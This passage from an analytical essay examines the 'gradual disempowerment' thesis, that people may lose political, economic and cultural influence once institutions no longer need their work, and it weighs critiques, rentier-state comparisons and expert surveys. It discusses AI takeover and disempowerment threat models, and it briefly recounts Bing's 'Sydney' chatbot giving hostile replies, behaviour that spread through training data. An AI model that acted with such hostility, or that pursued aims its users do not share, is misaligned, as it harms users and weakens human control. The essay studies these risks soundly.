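People can also blame and resent a human official, who will feel it, but they can only criticise a machine. Sparks and Jayaram take this advantage of human officials seriously, and suspect it is why many people would be uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. In a democracy, the people who make decisions and the people who live with those decisions can judge each other. A named official who had to answer for the council's model, and could change it, might preserve some of this.

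The public would also need to control the rules, not only be consulted about them. Maas points out that developers can invite citizens to help design a system and then ignore them, so participation would have force only if laws obliged developers to act on what citizens decide. For the council's model, this could mean barring the contractor from changing the pass mark without a public vote of the councillors, and letting independent testers check whether it had done so.

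Being able to leave matters most where people deal with companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's early work treated the difficulty of leaving a relationship as part of what makes domination possible. Someone who can easily get an equally good job has little to fear from her boss. If Hannah could move her records to another assistant in an afternoon, the maker of her current one would have little power over her, whatever it charged. But switching would not help her much if every assistant ran on the same company's model.

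Joan has no such exit, because there is only one council, so she depends entirely on her right to contest decisions and on public control of the rules. People under a superintelligence they could not stop would have these protections only as favours. It might set up courts, hold votes and let anyone leave, but it could take all of this away the next day.

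## Whether people keep their influence once institutions no longer need them

Joan can appeal because her councillors passed a rule that lets her. They have reason to keep it because residents like Joan pay the council's taxes, staff its offices and vote in its elections. If software did the office work and a levy on software companies paid for it, the councillors would have less to lose by scrapping the appeal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies.

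In the drift argument, people come to need machines too much to refuse their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that institutions may stop needing people. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without people, and that this may change once machines can do what people do. This could happen even if nobody forgot a skill and every machine were easy to understand.

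### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts, such as voting, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If machines take over the work and the thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
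4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People who lose influence over all of them may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

People exert *explicit* influence through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. *Implicit* influence is unintended and easier to miss. Someone who buys a coffee isn't trying to steer the economy, but farmers, shippers and baristas plan their work around what she will pay for. She can pay because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for work has been about 60 per cent of it for more than a century. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid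 to workers would go elsewhere unless someone redistributed it.

Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces let them pass, which armed machines would have done only if someone had instructed them to.

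Ideas have also depended on people to spread, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. But AI systems can now produce text, spread it and learn from it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody or hostile replies. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm, but offer it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

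The central claim needs some qualification, because being needed has often done people no good. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to make them work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. People are probably protected by being able to withhold something that others need, an ability the planters took away by force.

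States support some people they no longer need. Rich countries, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. But pensioners vote, and they have working children who would be furious if the payments stopped. It is harder to predict what would happen if the children were not needed either.

### Richer but less powerful

Suppose an economy produces £100 billion of goods a year, and people decide how to use £80 billion of it. Thirty years later it produces £1,000 billion, and people decide how to use £120 billion, while AI systems direct the rest. People control 50 per cent more than before, but their share has fallen from 80 to 12 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes *absolute* when people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If people's incomes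 rose by half while food and heating became three times as expensive, they could buy only half as much food and heating, though films and conversation might be almost free.

People could also lose influence over culture even as they gain better tools and wider audiences. Many Indigenous artists in North America have both, compared with their grandparents, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In politics, people might have safe streets and efficient services while ministers ask an AI system which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

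Someone who holds the benign view of dependence could reply that being 50% richer is good news. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if nobody's life got worse, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. Whether a falling share matters seems to depend on what people want. People with a small share of a huge economy can buy a better mattress, but they will lose an auction for farmland to bidders with seven times as much money.

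Pay may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. Workers' pay could therefore rise for years until shortly before it collapses.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to correct another only shifts the burden. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government can tax the companies that own it and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their income while the government depended less on them. A government that protected people from machine-made propaganda would likewise need new powers over what people could say and read. Giving voters more direct control would help only if machines had not already shaped what they wanted.

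Harmful influence can also pass from one system to another. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. But doctors and campaigners later changed public attitudes, governments taxed cigarettes and banned advertisements, and smoking fell. People start with a good deal of influence over all three systems, so it is not obvious why the links between them should make things worse. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that the campaigners had votes, money and expertise that politicians needed. They also expect firms and countries that hold back to lose out to their competitors.

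### An invented state budget

Suppose a government collects and spends £10 billion a month and has £12 billion in reserve. Taxes on people's work bring in £6 billion a month, and taxes on companies and property bring in the other £4 billion. A generation later, machines do most of the work. The government still collects £10 billion a month, but only £1 billion of it comes from taxes on people's work.

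If all the workers had refused to pay tax before automation, the government would have run out of money in two months. After automation, its money could last a year. Employers usually deduct the tax before paying workers, so a tax revolt would also need employers' help.

A general strike can do more damage than a tax revolt, because companies that cannot operate make no profits to tax. The table shows how much the government would lose each month under different assumptions about what a strike would shut down.

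| | Lost taxes on work | Other lost taxes | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £6 billion | £3 billion | 40 days |
| After, and machines run without people | £1 billion | none | 12 months |
| After, and a third of other revenue still needs people | £1 billion | £3 billion | 3 months |
| After, and a few hundred engineers keep the power on | £1 billion | £8 billion | 40 days |

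In the last case, a strike is as powerful as ever, although work brings in only a tenth of the revenue. Labour's share of revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much power workers have. But a government can bribe or replace a few hundred engineers far more easily than a whole workforce, and the engineers might bargain only for themselves.

Payments to citizens could give the government more power over strikers than they have over it. Suppose that after automation the government pays out £4 billion a month in income support, and that machines run without people. If everyone refuses to work and the government stops the payments, the strikers go hungry, while the government loses £1 billion a month in tax and saves £4 billion. Shops would sell less, which might cost the government another £1 billion at a tax rate of 25 per cent, but it would still be £2 billion a month better off.

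A strike could still achieve something in a country whose government no longer needed taxpayers. It would show officials and soldiers how many people objected, and a government facing an election might give in within a week. People who pay no tax have as many votes as people who pay a great deal, so people's influence depends largely on whether such a country keeps holding elections.

### States that live on oil

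Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and oil exporters are the usual examples. Kulveit and colleagues briefly cite them as evidence that a government becomes less answerable to its citizens when it doesn't need to tax them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

The Gulf monarchies fit this description fairly well. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive generous public services, but have little say in who governs them. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of its history, but the emir suspended it in 2024. The position of these comfortable citizens is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

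Qatar is a difficult case for the view that people have influence because institutions need them. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have far fewer rights and less influence than the citizens. The citizens live well even though the country needs them less. Citizenship, family ties and the rulers' wish for loyal subjects seem to matter more there than who does the work.

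Norway found its large oil fields in 1969 and has remained democratic. Its governments save much of the oil money in a public fund and regularly lose elections. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds for decades, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966. Both countries had elections before they had oil or diamond money. But neither is a perfect test. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and do most of the country's work, so their government has never been able to ignore them.

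Studies comparing many countries disagree about whether oil wealth makes them less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil may have mattered most in countries that were already badly governed.

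Even an oil state needs people to pump the oil. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped to bring down the Shah. When Venezuelan oil workers struck against President Hugo Chávez in 2002, he dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in power, though the industry lost much of its expertise. A government with machines to run the wells could dismiss strikers without that loss. Comparisons with oil states may therefore understate the danger of full automation, though Norway and Botswana give some reason to hope that good institutions can last a long time even when much of a government's income comes from natural resources, or from machines, rather than from its people's work.

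### Living on capital

People who lost their jobs to machines could live on income from shares in the companies that owned the machines, and would not need anyone to want their labour. Most people own few shares, but a government could give some to everyone while voters still had the power to insist on it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would protect people's power during very fast technological change. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a woman's investments grow by 5 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 20 per cent, after 20 years she is 2.7 times as rich, but her share of the economy is 7 per cent of what it was. Many aristocratic families stayed very comfortable for generations, so the example is much stronger evidence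 for a loss of relative power than for a loss of absolute power.

She could keep up by investing in the companies that grow fastest, and an AI adviser might help her find them. But she may not be allowed to buy shares in those companies while they are still private, and a fund that tracks the stock market misses their early growth. People and AI-run companies that could invest early would pull ahead of her.

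Property rights also depend on courts and police. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income. Shareholders have some protection because seizing their shares could frighten every other investor, including the AI companies. However, governments have often seized an unpopular minority's property while respecting everyone else's.

Owners can also keep legal ownership but lose control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King cannot spend what it collects. People might similarly own the whole economy on paper while machines decide what to do with it. But British kings resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688. If owners resist as hard, the loss of human control may be neither gradual nor peaceful.

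### If the machines are faithful

Critics argue that gradual disempowerment is not really a separate danger. In their view, either the AI systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their users don't share, or a few people control the AI and use it to rule everyone else. If every AI system faithfully did what its user wanted, Hannah's assistant could explain how a new law would affect her, vote with her shares as she wished, and help her join a million others with the same complaint. Companies would still use AI, but people would own the companies and could tell the AI to stop.

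Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did exactly what it was told. For example, two newspaper owners might each tell an AI editor to win readers, and their papers could end up like the two firms that dropped human review. If stories that provoke outrage win readers, both papers will print more of them than either owner would like.

Who keeps influence also depends on whom or what a faithful system obeys. If a ministry's AI obeys the president personally, the president gains enormous power. If it follows the ministry's rules and targets, officials may end up signing whatever it produces, with no particular person in charge. The critics can fairly ask why the officials wouldn't notice and change its instructions, especially with excellent AI advisers to warn them. A single ministry probably could correct its own system. But rival companies or countries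 would have to agree on who gives up what, and better advice alone does not produce that agreement. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich for life and left others to bear the consequences.

The critics are right that much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear could take the form of rule by a few people. To Joan, this might feel the same as a competitive race that all the owners would like to leave, since she would have no leverage over the council in either case. But the remedies differ. Breaking up companies and spreading ownership would help against a small elite, but would do little about the race and might even add competitors.

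### Resistance and conflict

Scenarios of slow decline tend to include very little protest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for this, as well as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how many smaller harms from AI could add up to a collapse. He argues that both accounts treat technology as the main driver of events, and that they include feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that would slow or reverse it.

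Jedlička thinks that people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI might change society more than the AI itself. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Their decision depends on what they believe about the technology. If customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who believe that AI is about to make them powerless might strike, elect different governments or attack data centres long before the belief came true. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a *social singularity*.

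This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as settled, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, answer that competition would make it hard to stop, and propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but the resistance also has to work. In the invented country, a general strike could be far weaker after automation. A violent struggle could also leave people worse off than the decline they feared. The two positions are compatible if people act early.

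In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. He does not try to settle how likely a takeover is. The distinction is useful here because AI could become powerful without making people powerless. When a town gets a railway, the railway company grows powerful, but the townspeople can also send their goods further. They lose only when they disagree with the company, over the route or the fares for instance, and cannot make it give way. Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that AI systems will do much more of society's work, but they give less evidence that people would then lose the conflicts that matter.

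### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. People might then feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life or lose mental abilities.

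The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions, the experts on average put the chance at 5 per cent or more for every risk and above 10 per cent for five of them. Loss of agency was not among the five, so its average estimate was between about 5 and 10 per cent.

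Two of the five risks were closer to the rival explanations of the danger. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the concentration of power in a few hands at 11 per cent with precautions and 18 per cent without. They also put the chance of one from inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent with precautions.

Some of the written comments come closer to the thesis than the ratings do. One expert thought people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off". The expert also expected the world to neglect the problem over the next five years, although those years might offer the best chance to prevent it. Another estimated a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from loss of agency without new precautions and 5 per cent with them, and named gradual disempowerment as one reason. That expert held users mainly responsible, while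 a third blamed the developers of general-purpose AI because they decide how much choice their systems leave to people.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in loss of agency. Five years is also a short time for judging a slow process, and the researchers suspect that experts could picture a catastrophic attack more easily than a catastrophic social change.

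Above all, the category covers different problems. Someone who can no longer plan her week without an assistant has lost some agency, but her government may be as answerable to her as ever. The study is evidence that many specialists take the general worry seriously, but much weaker evidence on whether institutions serve people because they need them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, does identify the replacement of human labour as a problem that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve, and suggests adding competition policy and worker protections.

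### How to tell whether it is happening

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individual conversations with Claude, but a person's influence over a government would not show up there. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures for whole societies:

- In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
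- In culture, they could track how much popular material people still create, and how many people have close relationships with AI.
- In politics, they could track how complicated laws become and how much AI contributes to writing and applying them.

These measures would be worth having, but each could change for reasons other than people losing influence. Tax law was hard to understand long before computers drafted any of it. A company might let AI make most of its decisions and still drop the system as soon as its shareholders complained. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people exert influence from AI that replaces their influence.

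A more direct test would be whether institutions still respond when people want something different. Suppose researchers in a country list ten issues on which public opinion shifts strongly, and find that the law changes to match on six of them within five years. They repeat the study after taxes on work have fallen from 60 to 10 per cent of revenue, and find that the law changes on only two. That would support the thesis, particularly if countries that had automated less showed no such fall. Researchers would have to choose the issues in advance. They would also need to check whether machines had shaped the opinions, because a government could easily pass the test by responding to opinions it had created itself.

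To separate Kulveit and colleagues' thesis from its rivals, researchers would also need to look at who gained and whether the AI systems followed instructions. If the law had started to follow the wishes of a few owners, that would be evidence of rule by an elite. If the AI systems had been disobeying their instructions, the problem would be misalignment. The strongest evidence for the thesis would be a country where many people owned the AI, the systems did as their users asked, and the government still stopped responding to anyone.

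The strongest evidence against the claim that people lose their influence once institutions no longer need them would be a country that lived mainly on machines' work for several decades while its voters kept removing governments, raising their own incomes and reversing decisions they regretted. A few prosperous years would be weak evidence, because Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity at first. They should say in advance how long such a country would have to last before they would change their minds. Otherwise they could dismiss any number of good years by saying that the decline had not started yet.
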